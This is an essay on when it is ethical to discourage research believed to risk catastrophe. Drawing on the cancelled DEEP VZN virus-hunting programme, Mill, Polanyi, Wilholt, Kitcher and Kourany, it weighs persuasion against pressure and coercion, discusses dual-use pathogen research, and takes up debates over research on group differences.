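# When Discouraging a Line of Research Is Wrong, and When Arguing That It Risks Catastrophe Is Legitimate

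## What it means to discourage a line of research

People who argue that a kind of research could cause a catastrophe usually hope that scientists will do less of it. Political philosophy, research ethics and science policy all bear on whether that hope, and the means people use to pursue it, are ethical. A line of research is a body of work with a common aim, rather than a single experiment, method or publication. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm at least as bad as many millions of deaths, up to human extinction. Many of the disputes are about research on dangerous pathogens. Others are about mirror life (hypothetical self-replicating organisms built from mirror images of the molecules of known life), solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and AI.

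Discouraging a line of research means trying to reduce how much of it is done, by any act from publishing an argument to passing a criminal statute. Much of the contested work is dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Critics can therefore be right about the danger even when the researchers have excellent intentions and a real claim to academic freedom, the protected liberty of scholars to choose questions, investigate them and publish what they find.

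### The end of a virus-hunting programme

In October 2021 the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a $125 million programme to find unknown animal viruses that might infect humans. That autumn Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a Washington Post article, *Manipulating viruses and risking pandemics is too dangerous. It’s time to stop*, asking why anyone was trying to teach the world to make viruses that could kill millions. In December he made the argument to a congressional subcommittee in written testimony, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021), which mentions the USAID project only in a footnote.

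Esvelt concluded that the federal government should stop paying for laboratory tests of whether an animal virus infects human cells, multiplies in them and spreads between animals chosen for their likeness to humans. A virus that does well in these tests is much more likely to be able to cause a pandemic, and once its genome is public, anyone who can assemble viruses from synthetic DNA has a blueprint for it. To estimate how many people have that skill, Esvelt started from the more than two million people worldwide who had earned relevant doctorates in thirty years. If one in twenty of them had trained in mammalian cell culture, and one in twenty of that group could follow an assembly protocol, more than 5,000 people could do it. Both fractions are assumptions, and changing the second to one in a hundred lowers the estimate to about 1,000.

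USAID did stop DEEP VZN. BMJ Group, which publishes the medical journal *The BMJ*, disclosed in September 2023 that agency officials had told Senate aides of the closure in July. According to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*, the program had about 10% of its promised money at that point and no permission to begin field work.

The evidence doesn't show that the published argument persuaded the funder. BMJ Group's account does not mention Esvelt. It attributes the programme's end to scrutiny from two Senate committees and to two White House officials, who privately advised USAID's head in December 2021 to shut it down. In a statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program*, Senator Risch said, "I held all funding for the program."

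John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that merely unwise conduct justifies reasoning with a person, persuading him or entreating him, but not compelling him or "visiting him with any evil" if he refuses. Esvelt's article is permissible by this standard. He owed his readers honesty and competence, but he took nothing from anyone by writing. The officials' advice also consisted of reasons, though they gave it in private, so the researchers had no chance to answer it. Risch's hold and USAID's final decision need a separate defence, because they stopped the money whether or not any virologist was persuaded.

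### Persuasion, pressure and coercion

Persuasion changes what researchers choose by giving them reasons they can assess and reject. Pressure changes what they choose by attaching social, professional or financial disadvantages to some choices, without legal force. Coercion stops research by law, penalties or threats. Suppression is the use of power instead of reasons to stop research or its communication, whether or not that is justified, and it can involve pressure or coercion.

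Some philosophers would object to the last clause. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes "moralised" views, on which only an illegitimate threat can coerce, so an employer who says "do your job or I will fire you" coerces nobody. On non-moralised views, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" does coerce, and acts rightly. The non-moralised usage seems better suited to disputes about research, because on the moralised one, calling a ban coercive already implies that it is wrong.

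Mill used "coercion" more widely, to cover public opinion as well as law. The two are worth distinguishing because a scientist under social pressure may still lawfully carry on if she can bear the consequences. Some real cases involve both, since a threat of dismissal is both a threat and a professional penalty.

People who agree on all the facts about a cancelled grant can still disagree about whether it was a penalty, because they may be comparing it with different baselines. Kiener explains that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline, and that Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern debate, distinguished two baselines, what normally happens and what morally ought to happen. The people who expected to run DEEP VZN lost something compared with the normal course of events, but they may have lost nothing that USAID owed them, because scientists have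 no standing right to public money for a particular project unless they have received a binding promise.

### The range of measures

In rough order of force, these are the main things people do to discourage a line of research:

- They publish a risk estimate, as Esvelt did with his figure of 5,000.
- They ask colleagues to stop. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and others published a letter calling on scientists to "voluntarily defer" some experiments that recombined DNA, a case that Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, recounts.
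- They condemn the work in public. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright said of virus hunting, in U.S. Right to Know's *Could our nation’s newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?*, that its only applications are finding and assessing agents for bioweapons.
- They refuse to collaborate. A laboratory might, for instance, decline to test samples from a virus-hunting team.
- They withdraw funds. In June 2025 the US National Institutes of Health halted work at a centre studying pathogens that could jump from animals to people. SafetyNews reports that the agency's order described the research as "unsafe for Americans" and did not elaborate on the risks.
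- They refuse publication. In the 1770s the French Académie des Sciences stopped considering papers on perpetual-motion machines, an example that the philosopher Heather Douglas gave to New Humanist in 2022.
- They prohibit the work by law. South Dakota made research on human embryonic stem cells a crime while California spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, as the legal scholar Hank Greely pointed out in the same article.
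- They threaten the researchers. Governments have gone as far as prison and execution, although Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, note that severe penalties have become rare.

Berg's request produced a moratorium, an agreed or imposed halt to a line of research, usually until stated conditions are met. The condition was a conference to discuss the hazards, and as far as anyone can tell, scientists kept to the halt. Esvelt also set a condition in his newspaper article, writing that the world should not learn to make pandemics "until we can reliably defend against them," as quoted by MIT News.

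The Académie's refusal is unusual on this list because it was meant to avoid wasted time, not danger. Clark and colleagues define scientific censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality, so a journal that rejects bad papers is not censoring them. They call censorship "hard" when authorities such as governments, universities or journals block dissemination, and "soft" when people use ostracism or damage to reputation.

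Soft discouragement, such as a public denunciation, may deter a scientist more than a lost grant would. Clark and colleagues cite research in which people said they would prefer various physical punishments to a damaged reputation. Measures can also have a chilling effect, which means that researchers avoid permitted work because they fear controversy or other consequences. For example, in 1996 the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention money to advocate or promote gun control. Douglas says that the agency misread this as a ban on all research into gun violence, until Congress clarified the law in 2018.

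### Why arguing and discouraging overlap

A risk argument is itself a form of discouragement. Esvelt published his estimate because he wanted the tests to stop, but his article could discourage virologists only by persuading them. A virologist who reads it can check the fractions, decide that the number of capable people is too small to matter, and go on working. Pressure and coercion, including Risch's hold, can stop research whether or not the researcher is convinced.

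Researchers are seldom the only audience for an argument against their research. Esvelt addressed his testimony to members of Congress, who could weigh his reasons and say no. But for a virologist on a federal grant, he was asking Congress to take away her money, whatever she thought of his reasons. Persuading people with power can amount to putting pressure on the people under that power. An advocate who does this has to defend both the risk claim and the measure he asks for, because a good case for the claim doesn't automatically justify the measure.

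Arguments can also damage people's standing without anyone intending it. A hiring committee convinced by Esvelt's case will think less of a candidate who hunts viruses. Later in *On Liberty*, Mill distinguishes between penalties that follow naturally from other people's low opinion and those they inflict to punish. We have a right to avoid a person's company, he writes, "though not to parade the avoidance." By this standard, a scientist may turn down a joint project she thinks reckless, but organising others to shun the team goes further. But Mill was writing about faults that harm only the person who has them. For conduct that injures others, he allowed open condemnation and, in grave cases, punishment, so his argument for restraint gives limited protection to research that might start a pandemic.

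Persuasion can be wrong even when no power is used, most plainly when someone lies about a risk or exaggerates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists other cases, including heightening a person's fear to change her mind and warning her that her friends will scorn her. Frightening people is not always manipulation, since a true account of a pandemic should be frightening, but it becomes a problem when the emotion is stronger than the facts justify.

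Leaving things out is a subtler fault. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines a speaker who sincerely believes a thesis but withholds a true fact that the listener might count against it, for fear that the fact would mislead. Campaigners must often feel this temptation. Mill sets a stricter standard for public discussion, praising those who state their opponents' case "keeping nothing back which tells" in its favour. Esvelt does fairly well by this standard. He reports that scientists had spent well over $100 million looking for pandemic viruses without finding a truly credible threat, which a sceptic could use to argue that the danger is remote. His claim that any virus capable of causing a pandemic "is a weapon of mass destruction" is more loaded.

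Even an accurate warning can do damage if it creates an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) gives the example of horsepox, a virus that scientists assembled from scratch. They published methods that could also be used to make related viruses, and media coverage then explained the implications to everyone else. A person who explains in detail why a result is dangerous may spread hazardous information in the same way.

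Coercion can be justified, usually on Mill's principle that power may be used against someone's will to prevent harm to others. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genomes of human embryos. He had forged the ethical approval for his experiment and later served a prison sentence, which few people regard as a serious violation of free inquiry.

### Objecting to a method and objecting to a line of research

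The complaint against He was largely about how he did the work. Someone can make it and still want research on embryo editing to continue under proper consent and review. Similarly, Greely says he would not ban all research into teenage acne, but he would ban research that makes teenagers unknowing participants. Silk (2019), in *Forbidden Knowledge in Scientific Research*, notes that the phrase "forbidden knowledge" covers both objections to method and worries about what the knowledge itself would do to society. A researcher can answer an objection to her method by changing it, but that won't answer an objection to the line of research itself.

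A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine the work going perfectly. Esvelt asks his readers to suppose that virus prediction never causes an accident and lets governments prevent every natural pandemic, then asks whether that would be worth giving thousands of people the power to release dozens of pandemic viruses. His objection still applies because he fears the successful result itself. USAID also referred to the aim when it said, as DT Next quotes it, that it would "cease funding projects with this specific objective."

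Risch's statement mixes the two. He complained that USAID lacked the oversight to keep any viruses it found secure, which better oversight could fix. But he also said that the risks far outweigh the benefits of "any such research", an objection that would remain even with better oversight. The two are also easy to mix in criticism of gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread between hosts. A critic who fears a leak is objecting to containment, but if she decides that no containment would be good enough, she is objecting to the research itself.

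Critics can abuse this distinction. Clark and colleagues describe reviewers who exaggerate flaws or make unreasonable demands to reject findings they dislike. A critic of a whole field can do the same by asking for another safeguard each time researchers put one in place. Researchers are then entitled to ask what would satisfy her, and if nothing would, she should say so and argue for that position.

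### Four points of dispute

People who accept all these distinctions can still disagree about whether DEEP VZN should have ended, partly because they disagree about how strong a risk claim has to be. Mill thought that "a definite risk of damage" to the public takes a case out of the province of liberty. It is far from obvious that an estimate of what unknown people might do with an undiscovered virus is definite in his sense.

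They may also disagree about how much research to stop and what the effects would be. Esvelt estimated that the experiments he opposed made up considerably less than 1% of virology, and he wanted the monitoring of animals and people to continue, whereas USAID cancelled a programme that would also have trained workers in 12 countries to collect viruses safely. Esvelt expected that if the United States and its allies stopped, others probably would not identify pandemic viruses for some years. Silk suggests that banned research might move to countries with laxer standards. He also quotes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's warning, about research on race and IQ, that opponents of a ban can pose as "the gallant heirs of Galileo."

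The remaining dispute is about the objector's role. A biologist who controls no funding, a White House adviser speaking in private and a senator who can block funding may all make the same claim about the same virus, but it is not clear that the same rules should apply to all three.

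## The case for answering dangerous research with argument alone

On one view, the biologist, the White House adviser and the senator may each argue against virus hunting as forcefully as they like, but none may use power to stop it. A virologist who has heard Esvelt's case and still wants to do the experiments should be free to do them. The main reason is that everyone loses something when someone in authority settles a disputed question for them. Most of the writers who supplied the arguments for this view made exceptions to it, and its defenders generally accept limits on how research is done. Freie Universität Berlin, for example, defends research against outside influence but denies that finding the truth justifies "any and all means".

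### Mill on silencing an opinion

A person who silences an opinion because he thinks it false may be mistaken, and silencing it stops others from discovering his mistake. Mill considered the objection that governments also act on fallible judgements when they levy taxes or go to war. He answered that we may presume an opinion true if everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has succeeded, but we may not assume it is true in order to prevent its refutation.

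Censors are no more justified in suppressing an opinion because it is dangerous than because it is false. Mill wrote that "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion", so a ruler can be as wrong about harm as about truth. His example was the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. Mill thought him the most enlightened man of his time, yet Marcus persecuted Christians because he believed they would break up society.

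Mill made two further arguments. The first is that rival doctrines often each contain part of the truth, and the unpopular one tends to contain the part that everyone else has neglected. The second is that if nobody disputes a belief, even a wholly true one, people forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means.

These arguments concern opinions, but an experiment is an act, and some experiments could kill people who have never heard of them. Mill held that an act that hurts others creates a *prima facie* case for punishing it, so quoting him isn't enough to defend laboratory research.

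Mill's argument from fallibility applies in part to research. He thought that people correct their mistakes by "discussion and experience", and experiments supply much of the experience. If governments stop all tests of whether animal viruses infect human cells, it will be harder to learn how common the dangerous ones are. But virologists will still be free to argue that stopping the tests is a mistake, and that freedom is the condition Mill set for acting on an opinion. A government can therefore stop an experiment without claiming to be infallible, provided it lets people contest the decision.

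The argument from partial truth is less useful to experimenters. Someone who withholds a protocol for assembling a virus does so because it works, not because she thinks it is false. The lesson about beliefs held without their grounds applies mainly to the ban. If nobody may question it, biologists will end up obeying a rule they can't explain, and they may not notice when the danger has passed. Secrecy makes this worse, since only people who have seen the protocol can check whether it is as dangerous as officials believe.

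### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

A separate argument comes from *The Republic of Science*, in which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) concluded that no central authority could organise scientists' work more efficiently than they do themselves when they choose problems in the light of one another's published results. He compared scientists to a group of helpers who have to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. Few pieces will fit together if each helper takes a share away and works alone, but helpers who work in sight of one another can respond whenever somebody else fits a piece. A supervisor who directed them all would reduce the group's effectiveness to that of one person.

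Polanyi had seen such an attempt in 1945, when a British funding committee asked the Royal Society to list subjects that universities were neglecting. He helped compile the list for chemistry, which he found vague and trivial, and the universities seem to have taken almost no notice of the exercise. This is a single episode told by an opponent of the scheme, which aimed to promote neglected subjects rather than avert a disaster.

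In January 1945 Michael Polanyi and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme, and neither could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity when asked for one. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. People who want to stop a line of research may be just as unable to foresee the benefits they would be giving up. But the use that Polanyi and Russell missed was a weapon, so the story is also a reason to distrust a researcher who promises that her work is harmless. Prediction is easier when a project aims directly at the hazard, as a search for viruses that could cause pandemics does.

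Polanyi mainly opposed attempts to direct science. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote, citing the Soviet Union, which stopped research in genetics for twenty-five years. He thus conceded that a state can stop a branch of science if it is willing to accept the harm. By his reasoning, some of that harm falls on scientists in neighbouring fields, who lose results they would have built on. How much they lose depends on how much research is stopped, and by Esvelt's own estimate the experiments he opposed were less than 1% of virology.

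Scientists also constantly discourage each other in the system that Polanyi admired. He noted that few laboratories would accept a student of extrasensory perception. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to transmit surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. Other physicists could find no fault with the experiments but ignored them. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by doing so, and he accepted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress good work for a while.

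Polanyi's tests of merit were plausibility, scientific value and originality, and did not include danger. A defender of his system has to explain why scientists may reject a project because it is implausible but not because it is dangerous. One possible answer is that scientists are trained to judge plausibility but not danger, though that is hardly a reason to leave judgments about danger to them. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

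### Wilholt's two arguments

The philosopher Torsten Wilholt offers a more moderate defence. Wilholt (2010), in *Scientific freedom*, reconstructed an epistemological argument and a political one, and Wilholt (2012) set out the limits of both for a wider German readership. He gave little weight to a third argument, that free people need knowledge and must therefore be free to seek it. He observed that public roads likewise add to everybody's freedom of movement, but nobody demands freedom of road-building. The third argument is a reason not to obstruct someone who investigates by her own means, but modern science is largely a joint enterprise that the public pays for.

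According to the epistemological argument, a community that wants knowledge should support a wide variety of approaches, because we find out only afterwards which ones were fruitful. The best way to get that variety is to let researchers choose. Wilholt thinks this works best for choices of method. It is harder to extend to the choice of question, because industrial and programme research has produced plenty of innovation on topics that somebody else set. The argument also supports freedom for individual researchers and groups, rather than independence for science as a whole from all outside interference. And it values freedom only as a means to knowledge, so the freedom can never be worth more to a community than the knowledge. This last limit matters most for dangerous research, because if a project is likely to produce a blueprint for a pandemic, the community may be better off without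 the blueprint, and the argument then gives no reason to leave people free to look for it.

The political argument is that citizens of a democracy need scientific knowledge to form political preferences that reflect their own interests and values. If the government controls how scientists produce that knowledge, it can shape the opinions of the citizens who are supposed to hold it to account. Wilholt quotes the mathematician Condorcet, who in 1792 wanted no public authority to be able to prevent the development of truths that went against its policies or interests. This is a strong argument against governments and similarly powerful bodies that try to secure or suppress particular results, as when a government stops scientists from studying a leak at its own laboratory. It has much less force against a halt to pathogen experiments for fear of an outbreak, unless the fear is a pretext.

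Wilholt concludes that both arguments have to be weighed against other interests each time someone invokes them, and that an appeal to scientific freedom should start a public debate, not end it. So although he gives two of the best reasons for free inquiry, he doesn't support the rule that dangerous research should be answered with argument alone.

### Danger as a pretext

Advocates of that rule can reply that governments do not weigh these matters carefully. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, point out that governments that persecute their opponents routinely justify the persecution by claiming that the opponents' speech is dangerous. The problem also arises in democracies. The paper cites the controls that Stephen Harper's government in Canada placed on scientists whose work bore on climate policy. This should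 worry anyone who hopes the state will restrain research to protect the public.

Honest regulators can make mistakes too. Evans and colleagues argue that an agency will tend to overestimate the harm from risky research, because people will blame it for a disaster it failed to prevent. It will also tend to underestimate the benefits, because they are usually remote and nobody will give it credit for them.

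These powers may do damage even if no official ever uses them. As Evans and colleagues report, the bioethicist David Resnik argues that the mere threat of censorship could deter scientists and so deprive society of the benefits of their work. Suppose a biologist is choosing between two projects, one plainly harmless and one that a regulator might consider dangerous. She can't tell in advance what the regulator will decide, and she could lose years of work if she guesses wrong, so she picks the first, even though the second may have been safe. Only measurement can show how often scientists behave this way.

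### The critic's own freedom

Someone who predicts that research will end in catastrophe is expressing an opinion, so Mill's arguments apply to her without the adjustments that an experiment requires. She may be right. If she is mostly wrong, she may still have noticed a hazard that the researchers overlooked, and if she is entirely wrong, they will understand their own safety measures better from having to answer her. Mill thought we should thank people who contest an accepted opinion, since they do work we would otherwise have to do ourselves.

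Silencing her is therefore the same kind of wrong as silencing a researcher. Ridicule can be too, when it replaces an answer. It gives her nothing to assess or rebut, and others who share her worry learn to keep quiet. Mill believed that social intolerance leads people to disguise their opinions but doesn't eliminate any. He didn't want the law to police invective, and he thought that a person with a secure income should be able to bear others' low opinion of her. But he thought that preventing someone from earning a living because of her opinions was as bad as imprisoning her. By that standard, a tenured professor whose colleagues laugh at her warnings has a much smaller complaint than a junior researcher who loses her post for giving the same warnings.

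Emerick (2021), in *The Limits of the Rights to Free Thought and Expression*, doubts that free debate can be fair. Emerick, a former Millian, now thinks that unequal power affects who gets a hearing and that some speech drives people out of the conversation. The paper's examples concern racism, but contempt for people who give warnings could plausibly have a similar effect, especially in a small field where the same few scientists referee papers and make appointments.

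Institutions can also remove critics instead of answering their arguments. In 2014, as concern about gain-of-function experiments was growing, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dismissed the original members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on dual-use research. Evans and colleagues note that the NIH both coordinated the board and was a main sponsor of such experiments. They don't show that the NIH dismissed anyone for unwelcome advice, but a funder with this power could dismiss advisers for that reason.

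The critic owes researchers the same treatment. Mill thought the worst offence in a controversy was to brand one's opponents as bad and immoral, and virologists can be branded that way too. But they are not entitled to be spared criticism. Henning (2023) defends a freedom that would protect science even from criticism based on reasons "of the wrong kind". If danger counted as such a reason, this freedom would protect researchers by restricting their critics, which someone who favours answering research with argument alone could not accept.

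### A cheap recipe for something like smallpox

Evans and colleagues test the position with a hypothetical case in which a laboratory discovers an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, a disease thought to have killed three times as many people in the twentieth century as all its wars. Suppose the scientists want to publish the method. If argument is the only permissible response, nobody may stop them from publishing it if they cannot be persuaded.

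Pleading with scientists sometimes works. The discoverers of a new strain of botulinum toxin agreed to keep its sequence secret while there was no known antitoxin, and it was published in 2015, after researchers had found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. But scientists need publications, and they may lack the classified information needed to judge how serious a threat is. In 2005 the journal *Science* published a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 50 to 100 million people. The US biosecurity board had unanimously supported publication, but Evans and colleagues report that the journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. One editor who felt that way would be enough to get a cheap recipe for smallpox published.

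Mill's confidence in discussion is little help here because he relied on people to discover and correct their errors. By the time a debate had established that publication was a mistake, anyone who wanted the instructions would have them. There is no good reason to believe an absolutist who insists that the benefits of open science will always be greater than the harm, or that censors will always do more damage than the worst pathogen.

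The better reply is to replace the absolute right with a strong presumption. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Evans and colleagues cite, argued for a categorical right to free speech but allowed that there may be some threshold of bad consequences at which it gives way. Below that threshold, regulators can't justify force by calculating that the expected harm of some research is slightly greater than the expected benefit. Until they can show an extraordinary danger, they have to rely on persuasion like everyone else.

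An exception of this kind need not undo the rule. Evans and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who thought a liberal government could ban instructions for making bombs out of everyday materials. Revolutionary political writing may also lead to violence, but if a government could suppress whatever raised the risk of violence, very little free speech would remain. The smallpox recipe resembles the bomb instructions, while a virologist's essay in favour of virus hunting and Esvelt's testimony against it both resemble the political writing, so the presumption protects them.

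It is less clear that a presumption would end the chilling effect. Evans and colleagues warn that if officials have discretion over how much extra weight to give scientific freedom, researchers still can't predict their decisions. In the hypothetical case, everyone also knows that the smallpox recipe exists, works and is easy to follow, which are points people usually dispute. The opponents of DEEP VZN had no such knowledge about any particular virus the programme might have found. A defender of the presumption can therefore agree to suppress the recipe and still oppose a law against virus hunting, unless the law's supporters can show that the danger is comparable.

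## The case that foreseeable harm limits free inquiry

The discoverers of the smallpox recipe have to decide whether they should publish it, even if no official may stop them. They also had to decide whether to look for it. People who think foreseeable harm limits free inquiry hold that scientists are as responsible for the consequences of such decisions as anyone else would be, and that they should sometimes leave a question alone. Not everyone who holds this view thinks the state may force scientists to do so.

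### No exemption for scientists

People usually deny this responsibility by separating science from technology. On this view, researchers find out what is true, and engineers, companies and politicians answer for what people do with it. Kitcher (2001), in *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, calls people who hold this view the "scientific faithful", but he thinks even they would make an exception in an extreme case. Suppose someone discovered that cooking broccoli, bananas and bluefish in the right combination caused an explosion far bigger than the one at Hiroshima. The only foreseeable uses are terrible, so the faithful may admit that the researcher has a duty to stop. They would add that the consequences of real research are hardly ever this predictable.

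The philosopher Heather Douglas rejects the separation altogether in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). Everyone has a general duty to avoid recklessness (knowingly imposing an unreasonable risk) and negligence (overlooking a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed). Scientists also have professional duties, such as reporting data honestly, but Douglas argues that these add to the general duties and do not replace them. They could replace them only if knowledge justified any harm, and we already deny that when we forbid experiments on people without their consent.

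Some jobs exempt people from responsibility for certain consequences of their work. A defence lawyer may try to get a guilty client acquitted, but only because a prosecutor and a judge are there to protect everybody else. Scientists could have a similar exemption if someone else judged the consequences of their research. But that person would have to watch their work closely and be able to overrule them, so scientists would escape responsibility by giving up autonomy, which would probably not appeal to anyone who values academic freedom.

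Douglas's standard doesn't require scientists to predict everything. Nobody can fairly blame James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron in 1932, for the atomic bomb, since his colleagues couldn't have foreseen it either. What a scientist can foresee may change halfway through a project. In 2001 Australian researchers put a mouse gene into the mousepox virus, hoping to control mice by sterilising them. According to Janet Kourany's chapter in Kourany and Carrier (2020), *Science and the Production of Ignorance*, they accidentally made a strain that killed even vaccinated mice, and perhaps discovered how to do the same with smallpox. If they had no reason to expect this, they were not negligent in doing the experiment. But once they had the result, they could foresee the danger of publishing it, so ignorance no longer excused them.

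David Koepsell, a philosopher and lawyer, discusses the mousepox case in *On Genies and Bottles* (2010). He argues that scientists share the blame when their work leads to a dangerous technology, and that this matters more as technologies come to threaten whole species. Research ethics developed to protect experimental subjects, and Koepsell wants scientists to extend its principles to humanity as a whole and to at least roughly weigh the benefits and harms before they pursue or publish something that could cause a catastrophe. He would also make moral education a condition of funding.

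The arguments of Douglas and Koepsell establish that a scientist has to weigh foreseeable harm, but neither claims that every risk is a reason to stop. Most research will pass this test. Philip Kitcher tried to specify conditions under which research fails it.

### Kitcher's argument

Kitcher's example is research into natural differences between groups, such as whether women or members of some races have less innate ability for certain roles. Such research does not risk a catastrophe. He published the argument in *An Argument about Free Inquiry* (1997) and again in his 2001 book.

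He starts from Mill. He thinks Mill's defence of free speech serves a deeper freedom, the freedom to choose and pursue one's own idea of a good life. If a kind of research makes some people less able to do this, a follower of Mill has a reason to object to it.

Imagine a society in which one group lives much worse than the rest, partly because people used to believe its members were naturally unsuited to desirable roles. Hardly anyone says so in public any more, but the belief survives in private. Scientists now propose to investigate whether it is true. Kitcher describes five conditions. The first two make up a political asymmetry and the other three an epistemic one:

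- If people think the evidence supports the old belief, attitudes will partly revert to what they were. If they think it refutes the belief, attitudes will hardly change.
- If the belief becomes widespread again, the group's lives will get worse, partly because governments will withdraw programmes that help them. The research offers the group no comparable gain.
- People give the belief more credence than the evidence warrants.
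- The evidence will probably be indecisive, so that a careful assessor would give the belief a probability of about one half.
- Most people are so biased that they will treat this indecisive evidence as near proof.

Let *p* be the probability that people take the research to support the belief, and *H* the harm to the group if they do. If they take it the other way, the group gains roughly nothing. The expected effect on the group is therefore −*pH*, which is negative whenever *p* is above zero. The epistemic conditions make *p* large. If there is an 80% chance that the evidence will be indecisive, and people nearly always read indecisive evidence as confirmation, *p* is close to 0.8 or higher. Under these conditions, the harm would also probably come from a mistake, so nobody can defend it by saying that people learned the truth.

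Kitcher concludes that if we shouldn't do things that can be expected to make the worst-off people worse off, scientists ought not to pursue such research. He considers the objection that scientists have a duty to seek the truth, but answers that the duty to protect people whose lives already go badly is much less controversial, and that such research is unlikely to find the truth anyway.

His evidence is better for the epistemic conditions than for the political ones. He says that from the skull measurers of the nineteenth century onwards, one theory of natural inequality after another won wide acceptance until somebody painstakingly exposed its flaws, and after a lull the next one appeared. For the political conditions he claims only a *prima facie* case, and he admits that confirming it would take a lot of sociological work. Yet he leaves it to defenders of the research to show that the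 harm would not follow. This is hard to reconcile with his answer to the worry that limits on inquiry would spread to valuable research. He answers that scientists should abandon a line of research only when the harm is clear, and otherwise give free inquiry the benefit of the doubt.

### A duty to refrain is not a licence to ban

An act can be wrong even if no one else has the right to prevent it. Breaking a promise to a friend is wrong, but few people would want the police to deal with it. Kitcher thinks that scientists ought not to do research that meets his five conditions, but that banning it would be "a further, illegitimate, step".

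Kitcher opposes a ban because he thinks it would make things worse. If the government prohibited research into race and IQ, people who privately believed in racial inferiority would conclude that it was hiding an uncomfortable truth. If a white child asked why nobody was allowed to study the question, the easy answer would be that everyone knows what the research would show. Kitcher doubts that withdrawing public money would work any better, since researchers could still present themselves as victims of censorship. He even suspects that publishing arguments like his own may be counterproductive.

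Kitcher doesn't expect private conscience to solve the problem either. The scientists most attracted to the subject are likely to share the bias he describes, so they will sincerely believe that earlier work was better than critics say or that new methods have fixed it. The people who have the moral duty will therefore probably not recognise it. As a practical step, he proposes studying when open debate works and when it fails.

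Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, thinks Kitcher has been too quick to reject explicit restrictions. She reads him as relying instead on the scientific community to discourage harmful research informally. But anyone who would see a ban as a cover-up could see informal discouragement the same way, so it also fails Kitcher's own test. It also gives vulnerable people less protection than a ban, because scientists can ignore it. The psychologist J. P. Rushton did, and his institute received almost $500,000 from a private fund to study racial differences in IQ. Victor suggests borrowing from US employment law, under which a hiring rule that disproportionately harms a protected group can be illegal, even if nobody intended the harm, unless the business really needs the rule.

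Kitcher can accept most of Victor's objection because it applies to a policy he doesn't recommend. He had already written that his argument couldn't support "public discouragement" of research. The objection does show, however, that he has little left to recommend. Victor's own proposal, a formal rule, protects people only if it prevents more harm than the backlash causes, and neither of them has measured the backlash.

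Kourany also wants tighter restrictions. She argued for them in *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* (Kourany, 2016) and developed the case in the later chapter. She looks at how the United States has resolved earlier conflicts between freedom of research and other rights. Since 1974, review boards have been able to reject federally funded experiments that fail to protect their human subjects. A 1993 law required publicly funded medical researchers to include women and minorities in their studies. After the mousepox result and similar work, journal editors agreed in 2003 that they might refuse papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits, and the government set up its biosecurity advisory board the next year.

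Kourany proposes a similar board for social research, which would include advocates for racial, ethnic and gender groups as well as leading social scientists. She thinks the restrictions would not censor particular findings, because they would rule out harmful questions whatever the answers were. As evidence of the harm, she cites experiments in which women did worse at mathematics after hearing that female underachievement was genetic. Psychologists have had mixed success in replicating related effects, so this evidence is weaker than she suggests. She concedes that the harm to each person is less than that of a serious illness, but argues that it has lasted for centuries and reached most of the population.

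James Flynn, a psychologist who opposed such restrictions, thought we would have lost a great deal under them. The argument over race and IQ led to the discovery that IQ scores have risen from one generation to the next, which is evidence that they do not depend on biology alone. If he is right, the disadvantaged did gain something from the research, contrary to Kitcher's political conditions. Kourany answers that Flynn leaves out what scientists might have found if they had spent those decades on something else.

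Kitcher's best reply to Kourany is that her precedents lack the feature that makes a ban on the kind of research he discusses backfire. Nobody infers from a rule about consent that the government is hiding the results of experiments done without it. But if a board that included racial advocates forbade questions about race, many people would infer that the answers were being hidden. Kourany is right in principle that the rule is neutral between answers, but that would not reassure anyone who already believed they knew the answer.

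### Who stays in the field

In *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, the philosopher Mark Mercer defends the research and argues that Kitcher exaggerates how much beliefs about groups affect the way people treat one another. Mercer tries to respond to each person's own qualities, and thinks most people's commitment to fairness matters more than their beliefs about averages. If he is right, research on averages will do little harm.

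This is plausible for everyday encounters, but much of the harm Kitcher fears can occur without anyone treating an individual unfairly. A voter who is fair to every individual may still support cutting a programme for girls in science if she believes its goal is impossible. A girl who hears that her sex lacks the talent may give up before anyone has treated her unfairly. Kitcher would also ask Mercer for evidence that these consequences do not follow, and Mercer's appeal to his own conduct doesn't provide it.

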